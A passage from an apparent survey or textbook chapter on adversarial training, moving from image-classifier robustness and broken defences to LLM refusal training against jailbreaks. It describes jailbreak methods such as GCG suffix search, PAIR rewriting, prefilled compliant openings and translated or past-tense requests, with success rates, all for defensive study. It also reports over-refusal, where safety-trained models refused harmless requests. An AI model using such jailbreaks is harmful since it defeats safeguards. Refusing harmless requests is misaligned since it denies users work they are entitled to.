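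Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network's weights every 100 batches. Between two of these saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving gradually from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones destroyed about three quarters of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so the loss gave almost no sign of the collapse.

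Pan proposed resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under a ten-step attack dropped on held-out images. Combined with penalties that keep the network's outputs similar before and after an attack, this prevented the collapse in every run. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the combination produced slightly more robust networks than multi-step training with about half the computation. The reset alone did not prevent the collapse in plain one-step training, where the running average eventually drifted too. The method also needs a reliable attack to detect when to reset. A three-step attack would have missed the collapse, because accuracy under it rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the network.

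### Defences that only looked strong

The same problem misled people who were testing finished defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference, all presented as resistant to attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly.

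Their attacks got around the obstacle in three ways:

- Some defences first cleaned the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attack ran this operation as usual but, when computing gradients, treated it as if it left the image unchanged.
- Some defences altered each image at random. The attack averaged the gradient over many random alterations.
- Some defences passed the image through a long chain of computations in which gradients vanished or exploded. The attack rewrote the problem in terms of other variables that avoided the chain.

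The two defences that did not rely on masking were forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The cascade method kept 15% accuracy when the limit on perturbations was half as large.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is missing damaging changes. A test is suspect if one-step attacks do better than multi-step ones, if attacks that don't use gradients do better than those that do, or if random search finds errors that a gradient attack missed. It is also suspect if raising the limit doesn't make the attack more successful, or if even an unlimited attack fails on some images. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban's 70% accuracy should have raised suspicion for this last reason, because the limit was large enough to turn every image grey.

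Adaptive attacks are attacks designed for a particular defence. Almost no new defences came with tests against them in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. The original tests had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

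One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image altered which outputs were kept, so the loss changed abruptly and its gradient was of little use. Combined with adversarial training, this defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The defence had made adversarial training worse, because the attack used in training no longer found damaging changes.

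Another defence added random noise to each image and rejected it if the network's scores changed too much. Its reported detection rate was 71.4%. Standard attacks were easy to detect because they produced images that were either unusually close to the boundary between classes or classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, even after noise was added. These images always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of them.

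No single attack worked against all thirteen defences, so no fixed set of attacks can replace a careful attempt to break each new one.

### Maximizing the wrong quantity

Even a search that always finds the highest loss may miss the attacker's best response, because an attacker wants errors and a high loss does not always mean an error. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of weakness in the tests of five of the thirteen defences they studied. Robey and colleagues argue that it affects adversarial training in general.

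For the defender, the usual loss is a reasonable substitute for the number of errors. If a network answers incorrectly, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Therefore

$$\text{error} \le \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

where the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the defender gets the worst-case loss below 0.69, no permitted change can cause an error.

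An attacker who raises an upper bound on the error does not necessarily cause an error. With $K$ classes, only a loss above $\ln K$ guarantees a wrong answer, because the correct class then has a probability below $1/K$ and some other class must have a higher one. This threshold is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand. Between 0.69 and the threshold, the network can be right or wrong at the same loss, which is why the attacker in the earlier ten-class example chose a change that caused no error.

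Robey and colleagues replace the min-max problem with a bilevel one. Let $f_\theta(x)_j$ be the network's score for class $j$. The defender solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big]$$

where the attacker chooses

$$\delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \max_{j\ne y}\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

The quantity in brackets is positive when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one, so maximizing it finds an error whenever one exists. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work as a chapter, explains that both sides would ideally optimize the number of errors, but gradient methods can't optimize it directly.

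In practice, the attacker runs a separate search for each wrong class, nine per image on CIFAR-10, and keeps the best result. The method matched and sometimes outperformed the strongest existing attacks on trained networks, but training with it did little to improve robustness.

The weakness matters less for some networks than for others. Mądry and colleagues had also attacked their CIFAR-10 network by maximizing a wrong class's lead over the correct one. Its accuracy was 46.8% under 30 steps of that attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD, so the usual loss worked well enough for attacking this network. The bilevel version also has a drawback: Danskin's theorem no longer justifies holding the attack fixed when updating the network, because the attack and the training now optimize different quantities.

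### Three ways to retrain

A defender can simulate the attack perfectly and still never reach a stable classifier. In a simple example, "phonology" and "syntax" are again signs of legitimate mail, and a spammer has room to add only one of them to each message. The filter divides one unit of weight between the two words, giving $u$ to "phonology" and $1-u$ to "syntax". Adding a word lowers a message's spam score by that word's weight, and the provider wants this reduction to be small.

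The provider could train each new filter on the last round's spam. If the spammer last used "phonology", the provider's best reply is to give that word no weight and put the full unit of weight on "syntax".

| Round | Word in the last round's spam | New value of $u$ | Spammer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | phonology | 0 | syntax |
| 2 | syntax | 1 | phonology |
| 3 | phonology | 0 | syntax |

Play repeats every two rounds, like the oscillation Dalvi and colleagues saw in their simulation, and the spammer lowers the score by the full unit each time.

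Training on all past spam slows the cycle but doesn't end it. If a share $s$ of past spam used "phonology", the average reduction is $su+(1-s)(1-u)$. This is linear in $u$, so the best filter still puts all its weight on the word that spammers have used less. If the provider keeps the current filter in a tie, $u$ goes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, .... Its average approaches 1/2, but each new filter remains easy to beat. Game theorists call a similar procedure fictitious play, in which each player replies to the other's whole record. In zero-sum games with finitely many moves, the players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium even if their latest moves never settle.

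The provider could instead adjust the filter in small steps, each reducing the worst case for the current weights, $\max(u,1-u)$. From $u=0.9$, steps of 0.1 lead to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If the steps shrink over time, the filter settles at $u=1/2$, where either word lowers the score by only half a unit.

Choosing the filter at random also breaks the cycle. If the provider uses $u=0$ or $u=1$ with equal probability, and the spammer must choose a word without knowing which, either word lowers the score by half a unit on average. If the spammer also picks each word half the time, no other filter would do better, so neither side has a reason to change.

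### Weights that change sign every round

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proved that the same kind of cycle can occur with an ordinary linear classifier. Feature $i$ has an average value of $y\mu_i$, where the class $y$ is +1 or −1, and the attacker can change the feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average connection with the class.

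The attacker and defender take turns making their best responses. The attacker makes the worst change for the last classifier, and the defender then finds the best classifier for the altered data. If a non-robust feature has $\mu_i=0.01$ and a positive weight, an attack with ε = 0.02 moves its average for class +1 from 0.01 to −0.01, and the defender gives it a negative weight. The next attack moves the original average up to 0.03, and the defender makes the weight positive again. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

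This game has an equilibrium, in which the classifier is unique and gives non-robust features no weight. The attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, although it could shift it by 0.02. This makes the feature's average zero for both classes, so the feature no longer helps to tell them apart. A larger shift would make the feature useful again, with the opposite sign.

For a linear classifier, the defender can find this solution by putting the formula for the worst change into the loss and minimizing that loss directly. Balcan and colleagues compared this method with alternating best responses on artificial data that had many non-robust features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. Alternating best responses gave 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack, while direct minimization gave about 70% on both. When they trained linear classifiers to tell 0 from 1 on MNIST,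 direct minimization reached about 80% accuracy under attack by the tenth round, compared with 20% for the alternating method.

Balcan and colleagues describe standard adversarial training as this kind of alternation. The comparison is loose because standard training updates the network once before computing a new attack, whereas their defender fully adapts to each attack. In their experiments, the alternating method was about as robust as direct minimization when it made one update per attack. A second update lowered its accuracy under attack by about 10 points, and a third by almost 20.

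By Danskin's theorem, the first update is the same in both methods, so the result for one update, which has been called surprising, is to be expected. Later updates keep adapting to an attack that is no longer the worst one. Adversarial training can avoid this cycle by recomputing the attack often, but no comparable theorem guarantees convergence for neural networks.

### When a fixed classifier is not enough

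An equilibrium is pure if each side has one fixed move, and mixed if the sides choose among several moves with set probabilities. The two-word filter shows why a pure equilibrium may not exist. Suppose a spam message gets through if the added word lowers its score by at least some gap $g$, and the provider cares only about whether the message gets through.

If $g$ is 0.6, an even split of the weight blocks the message whichever word the spammer adds. If $g$ is 0.4, every fixed filter fails, because the two weights add up to 1 and can't both be below 0.4. Choosing at random between $u=0$ and $u=1$ would still block half the spam. Randomness is therefore useful when no single fixed filter can block every attack.

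Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, found that fixed classifiers are enough when both the loss and the set of classifiers are convex. The game that Balcan and colleagues studied has a pure equilibrium even though it does not fit the usual convex theory. A fixed classifier can also be optimal when the classes are far enough apart. But earlier work had proved that no convex loss is a good substitute for the number of errors under attack, which makes the convex case less useful.

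Other assumptions rule out a pure equilibrium. According to Balcan and colleagues, Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that none exists if the attacker changes an input only when that would alter the prediction. The attacker in standard adversarial training changes the input regardless. A small difference in the attacker's motives can therefore determine whether a stable fixed classifier exists.

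With randomness on both sides, Meunier and colleagues proved a much more general result. Let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over classifiers, and $Q$ a distribution of inputs that the attacker can produce within the limit. Then

$$\inf_\mu\ \max_Q\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]=\max_Q\ \inf_\mu\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]$$

where the expectation is over classifiers $\theta$ drawn from $\mu$ and inputs drawn from $Q$. (An infimum is a minimum that the defender may only be able to approach.) The defender can guarantee almost the same loss going first as going second, as in von Neumann's theorem. The result requires a bounded loss and a mild form of continuity, which the count of errors satisfies for ordinary neural networks.

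The game therefore always has approximate mixed equilibria, in which the defender gets as close as desired to the best possible result. An exact equilibrium exists if some mixture achieves that result, as one always does when the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers.

### What randomized classifiers gain

Meunier and colleagues give an example with points on a line. Half the points belong to class −1 and are at 0. The other half belong to class +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels only points below −1/2 as class +1, and another labels only points above 1/2 as class +1. Each classifier has an error rate of 1/4 without an attack and 1 under attack.

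If the defender picks one of the two classifiers at random, the attacker can still cause an error on every point of class +1 by moving it to 0. But a point of class −1 can move to only one side, where only one of the classifiers errs. The error rate under attack falls to 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Mixing helps here only because the defender is limited to these two classifiers. A classifier that put every point in class −1 would have an error rate of 1/2, with or without an attack.

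The gain on images was small. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of two to four networks on CIFAR-10, computing each attack against the whole mixture. They tested the mixtures with a strong version of PGD that they had adapted to random classifiers. The mixtures were just over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network, and about as accurate on unaltered images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The mixtures also had far more parameters in total than the single network, so the test doesn't show whether a mixture is a better use of computing power than one larger network.

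*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses a simpler method. It makes a finite table of known attacks and defences and uses linear programming to compute the best probabilities for choosing among them. This is fast, but the guarantee covers only the attacks in the table.

Randomness also protects less when attackers can retry. If a filter makes a new random choice for every message and blocks half of the disguised spam, a spammer who sends five copies has a 97% chance of getting at least one through. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar weakness in one of the thirteen defences they examined, which used random sampling and misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images on each attempt. An attacker could submit the same image until the defence misclassified it. A provider could keep each random choice for longer, but spammers could then use test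 messages to work out which filter was running.

Mixing may be more useful when attacks have a cost. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) studies a defender who can choose between classifiers with different accuracy and robustness, and an attacker who attacks only if the success rate is high enough. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of attacks that the ordinary and the robust classifier withstand, and let $m$ be the success rate at which the attacker just breaks even. In the mixed equilibrium, the defender uses the ordinary classifier with probability

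$$\frac{r_2-1+m}{r_2-r_1}$$

Suppose the ordinary classifier withstands no attacks, the robust one withstands half, and the attacker breaks even at a success rate of 60%. The defender then uses the ordinary classifier for 20% of inputs, and attacks succeed 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. A defender who could commit first would use the ordinary classifier slightly less often, so that the attacker would lose by attacking.

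## Refusal training as a min-max problem

A prompt that gets past a model's safety training is known as a jailbreak. Refusal training becomes a min-max problem when developers search for jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them. The input is a harmful request $x$, and the permitted set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ contains rewordings of it and versions with added text. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes the response $y$ to the altered request $\tilde x$. Let $h(x,y)$ be 1 if the response helps with the original harmful request and 0 otherwise. The objective is

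$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)}\,h(x,y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[L_{\text{help}}(\theta,b)\big]$$

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) gives the first term in this form. A model could reduce that term to zero by refusing everything, so developers add a second term that penalizes unhelpful answers to harmless requests $b$. The simulated attacker usually alters only the harmful requests, as a realistic spammer alters only spam.

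### Fixed examples and searched attacks

The judgement $h$ is either 0 or 1 and depends on words that the model picks one at a time, so it gives training no useful gradient. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, used two surrogate losses instead. Let $t$ be the opening of a compliant answer and $r$ a refusal. Then

$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(t\mid\tilde x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid\tilde x)$$

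The away loss is 2.30 if an attack gives the compliant opening a probability of 90%, and 0.11 if the probability is 10%. The toward loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely.

Ordinary refusal training applies such losses to a fixed list of harmful requests. Adversarial training instead searches for an $\tilde x$ that works against the current model. Training on a fixed list of old jailbreaks can't replace this search, because those attacks don't adapt as the model changes. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven open models from five developers, and attacks that obscure the wording of a request had some success against all of them. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

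This game is only roughly zero-sum, because the attacker in HarmBench makes the compliant opening as likely as possible, which maximizes the away loss but not necessarily the toward loss. Danskin's theorem therefore justifies holding the attack fixed only for the away loss.

### Why the search is harder in text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a request. An image attack can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the loss rises, but a text attack has to replace one whole token with another. It can use the gradient to pick promising replacements, but it has to run the model on each one to find out whether it works.

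The permitted set is also hard to define. Projection brings an altered image back within the permitted limit, but no similar operation turns an arbitrary string into the nearest one that makes the same request. The number of changed tokens doesn't measure the change in meaning, since a translation may change every token and keep the meaning, while deleting "not" may reverse it.

In 2024, researchers tried searching in three places: the tokens, the vectors that represent them, and the network's internal activations.

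### Searching over tokens

Mazeika and colleagues trained against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that repeatedly replaces tokens in an added string to make a compliant opening more likely. One search took about 20 minutes on a single high-end processor, for models with 7 billion parameters. To save time, they drew on earlier work on fast adversarial training and kept a pool of 180 attacks that they improved gradually. Their method, R2D2, repeats these steps:

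1. Draw 8 attacks from the pool and run 5 GCG steps on each against the current model.
2. Compute the away and toward losses on the improved attacks, and an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations.
3. Update the model to lower the sum of the three losses.
4. After every 50 updates, restart 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

R2D2's 500 training updates took 16 hours on eight processors, or 128 processor-hours. Running every search from scratch would have taken about 1,333 processor-hours for the attacks alone.

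GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model and 31.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, a safety-trained model of the same size. R2D2 lowered the success rate of every attack tested, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need to include several kinds of attack.

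The model had also learned to refuse commands, because its training data consisted mostly of commands. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that it refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when they asked politely, and that polite wording also got answers to harmful requests.

### Searching over word embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues let the attacker move these numbers directly. If $E(v_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th token, the permitted set contains

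$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\ \dots,\ E(v_n)+\delta_n \qquad\text{with}\quad \|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon$$

The search is now continuous, so gradient steps work as they do for images. The attacker took ten steps towards a chosen harmful answer. Training then updated the model using the away and toward losses, plus a loss on harmless conversations.

Each attack by Xhonneux and colleagues took 10 forward and 10 backward passes through the network, while R2D2 took 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes. They estimated that their whole training run needed 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

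Learning to resist the altered embeddings also helped against real text, which had been uncertain because most of these embeddings correspond to no real token. None of the text attacks in their tests appeared in training. PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against their version of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, compared with 40% against R2D2. A variant of the method stopped every attack they tried on a smaller model, although they used only 40 harmful requests. PAIR still often succeeded against two other models. Running the variant's fine-tuning without attacks did not improve robustness, so the attacks were necessary.

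Later work has tried to explain why this transfers to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified model trained on altered embeddings and then attacked on its original inputs. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related 2025 result that training on added strings of one length can protect against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length. But both results concern additions to a request, and the changes allowed to each embedding may not include a complete rewording.

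### Searching over internal activations

The attacker can also alter the numbers that the network computes in later layers. Let $f$ be the part of the network before the altered layer and $g$ the part after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, solved

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

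The method doesn't assume that a real attacker has access to these activations. Casper and colleagues hoped that later layers represent concepts more directly than the input does, so a small change there might trigger a failure that would be hard to find by searching through text. On photographs, their method improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 kinds of attack left out of training. They did not test jailbreaks, and the results depended on which layer they altered.

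In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an attacker that looks for activations that produce a particular harmful answer, instead of raising the loss on the refusal in any way it can. The attacker uses PGD to alter four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the request. They combined this with the embedding attack. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

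| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example dialogues | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training on fixed examples helped against most of these attacks, but PAIR succeeded more often than before. Adding the simulated attacks lowered every attack's success rate, though the combined method used nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. On Llama 2, it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find jailbreaks by hand.

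### Requests that the training data missed

A search around each training request finds only nearby failures. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may resist an elaborate optimized string and still comply when someone translates the same request or puts it in the past tense. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of natural language.

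Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) starts with harmful answers and uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to generate requests that would fit each answer. DAT keeps the 16 most effective requests for each type of harm and runs the embedding attack around each one. The generated requests broaden the training data, and the embedding attack finds the worst case near each request.

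Hu and colleagues tested it on 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N tries many random distortions of a request, and inpainting uses requests generated by a diffusion model. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of five attacks succeeded.

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
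| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Activation attacks | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Token and embedding attacks | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated requests, no embedding attack | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The fourth row is *MixAT* (2025), which combined token and embedding attacks because its experiments suggested that either kind alone generalizes poorly. The resulting model was still vulnerable to inpainting. Training on generated requests without the embedding attack instead left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N. DAT needed both the generated requests and the embedding attack to do well overall.

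However, inpainting was an unseen attack only for the older methods. DAT had trained on requests from the same kind of generator, so its 32% measures how well it generalizes to new harmful requests, not to a new kind of attack. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later retested DAT on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using their own, stronger version of PAIR. It succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 0% for PAIR in the original tests, and the rate at which at least one attack succeeded rose from 18% to 44%.

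### Why a stock refusal is not enough

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so it can start to comply and then refuse. Training it to write "Sorry, I can't do that" teaches it how to start an answer and how to continue after each word of that sentence, but doesn't directly teach it what to write after "Sure, here is".

Akhondzadeh and colleagues define the recovery probability $r(\tilde x,w)$ as the chance that the model eventually refuses after writing $w$. They prove that two models can have the same loss on the stock refusal even if one always recovers from a compliant opening $w$ and the other never does. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities after different openings can vary independently. A real network uses the same parameters for all openings, so training on one may help with another, but the loss doesn't require this.

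Suppose a model writes a certain compliant opening 0.1% of the time and refuses otherwise. Its overall refusal rate is 100% if it always recovers and refuses after that opening, and 99.9% if it never recovers. An ordinary test would barely detect the difference. But if an attack raises the probability of the opening to 50%, the model that never recovers will comply half the time.

DAT's effect on Qwen fits this explanation. Of 100,000 answers to harmful requests, 99.66% were the same sentence, word for word. DAT made that sentence more likely than in the original model, but other ways of refusing much less likely. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the DAT model almost never went on to refuse. It complied in a minority of cases, but mostly stopped early or repeated itself.

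### Learning from the model's own safe behaviour

A model that answers a request under attack often refuses the plain version. Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) uses this through distillation, which trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In ASD, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student, and the student is trained on the attacked request to match the teacher's probabilities on the original.

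Each round goes as follows:

1. Search for attacks that work against the current model, using several methods, and collect the successes.
2. Have the student answer these attacked requests, and keep the answers that an automatic judge rates as harmful.
3. At every token of such an answer, compute the teacher's probabilities for the next token, given the original request and the same partial answer.
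4. Adjust the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. Do the same with harmless requests, which both copies see unaltered, so that the student stays close to its earlier behaviour.

After each round, the updated student becomes both the student and the teacher for the next round. If the original model doesn't refuse reliably, the teacher can also receive an instruction saying that the request is harmful. The teacher received this instruction for Llama but not for Qwen.

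Let $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ be the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token $v$. The loss is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\|q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is zero when the two agree. Suppose that after "Sure, here is", the student gives a 90% probability to a word that continues the harmful answer and 10% to one that turns towards a refusal, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 1.15. If training moves the student to 50% each, it falls to 0.22. The student doesn't have to learn any particular sentence, and it gets this correction at the points where its own answers went wrong.

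Matching the teacher also limits how far their recovery probabilities can differ. If $K(w)$ is the total expected divergence over the rest of the answer after $w$, then

$$\big|r_{\text{student}}(\tilde x,w)-r_{\text{teacher}}(x,w)\big|\le\sqrt{K(w)/2}$$

If the teacher recovers 90% of the time and $K(w)$ is 0.02, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. The bound is of little use if the teacher rarely recovers. The training loss only approximates $K(w)$, so a low loss does not guarantee recovery.

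### What self-distillation gained and lost

Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested ASD on the same 100 harmful requests as DAT and measured over-refusal with 250 harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. "Any attack" again covers five methods.

| Model and training | PAIR | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 92% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
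| Qwen, DAT | 35% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen, ASD | 3% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, DAT then ASD | 0% | 1% | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama, original | 70% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama, activation attacks | 56% | 92% | 96% | 52.8% |
| Llama, DAT | 38% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama, ASD | 0% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

ASD had the lowest overall attack success rate on both models when used alone, and adding it to DAT lowered Qwen's rate to 1%. It also made over-refusal worse on Qwen. One response from the trained model described terminating a Python process as inappropriate, then gave the commands for it. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge tests hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

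The 8% figure for Llama is probably a little optimistic. The researchers trained for ten rounds and reported the seventh because it had the lowest rate on these test requests. The rates were 14% and 16% after rounds nine and ten. The attacks were also mostly of the same kinds as in training, so these results, like DAT's, mainly show generalization to new requests.

The evidence on recovery is mixed too. After eight tokens of a compliant answer, the ASD version of Qwen refused more often than the DAT version. On Llama, the ASD version explicitly refused in 6% of cases and the DAT version in 16%, while both complied in 9%. Better recovery therefore can't fully explain why ASD did better against attacks on Llama.

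A separate experiment on Llama replaced distillation with ordinary training on the teacher's complete answers. After one round, attacks succeeded 51% of the time against this version, compared with 98% against ASD, but it answered only 40.4% of the harmless requests, compared with 75.6% for ASD. After three rounds, attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and it answered 3.6% of the harmless requests. When ASD was trained without its harmless examples, attacks succeeded 1% of the time after one round, and the model answered none of the harmless requests. Ordinary training and full ASD never reached the same level of robustness in this experiment, so it doesn't show which has the better trade-off between robustness and answering harmless requests.

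### Attacks of a kind not used in training

In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested generalization more directly. They argue that activation attacks aimed at one fixed harmful answer keep producing the same kind of failure. Their attacker instead changes an early layer's activations in many directions, chosen to have large and different effects on a later layer.

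To measure this, they put the average effect of each direction in its own column of a matrix $C$ and maximize the matrix's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Two effects of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 1.41 if they point the same way and 2 if they are perpendicular. The attacker therefore gains more from a new kind of failure than from repeating an old one. The model then learns to refuse under all the changes found.

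Training used plain harmful requests and no jailbreak prompts. The tests covered seven kinds of jailbreak and scored answers from 0 to 100 by how harmful they were. For requests disguised as programming tasks, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.3, four earlier methods scored between 18.9 and 20.2, and the new method scored 6.3. For requests in other languages, the earlier methods lowered the score from 15.8 to about 6, and the new one lowered it to 3.7. The new method raised over-refusal from 5.6% to 12.5%, a smaller increase than the earlier methods caused on this model.

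The variety of directions mattered more than their number. Training on the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as training on all 512. Training with no attacker reached the lowest training loss but left the model much easier to break. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker explores only changes near the model's normal activations.

Other results suggest that a defence can generalize without training on varied attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns to strengthen or weaken selected attention heads, the components of a model that pass information between positions in the text. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when the training data also included two families of jailbreaks. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. Adjusting a limited set of components may leave less room to memorize particular attacks than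 retraining much of the network, but this comparison doesn't test that explanation.

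## Training an attacking model alongside the defending one

A search over tokens or embeddings has to start again for each new request, but a language model trained to write attacks can use what it learns from one request on the next. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Ethan Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 trained one language model to red-team another, meaning to attack it to find its faults. They used a classifier of toxic text to reward the attacks that worked, and kept the target model fixed. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) described red-teaming as a game with many rounds. More recent methods train both models in the same run.

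### One round of joint training

A typical round has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a request and rewrites it to make the defender respond wrongly.
2. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the original.
3. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the answer and checks that the rewritten request still asks for the same thing.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both models, making outputs with high scores more likely and outputs with low scores less likely.

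This needs no gradient through the defender, so it doesn't matter that text can't change in small steps. In one common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the attacker writes several attacks on the same request, and training compares each score with the group's:

$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If four attacks score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so training makes the first more likely. If all four score 0, every advantage is zero, so an attacker that never succeeds cannot improve.

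### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The method, Self-RedTeam, gives the model different instructions for each role and hides each side's reasoning from the other. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests, trying to make the harmless ones look suspicious enough for the defender to refuse.

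The main rewards are zero-sum. One part depends on whether the answer is harmful and the other on whether the defender was right to refuse or answer. If each part is worth 1 point, the totals are:

| Rewritten request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Helps | 2 | −2 |
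| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything averages 1 point when harmful and harmless requests are equally common, and one that always decides correctly averages 2. The attacker is also rewarded for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

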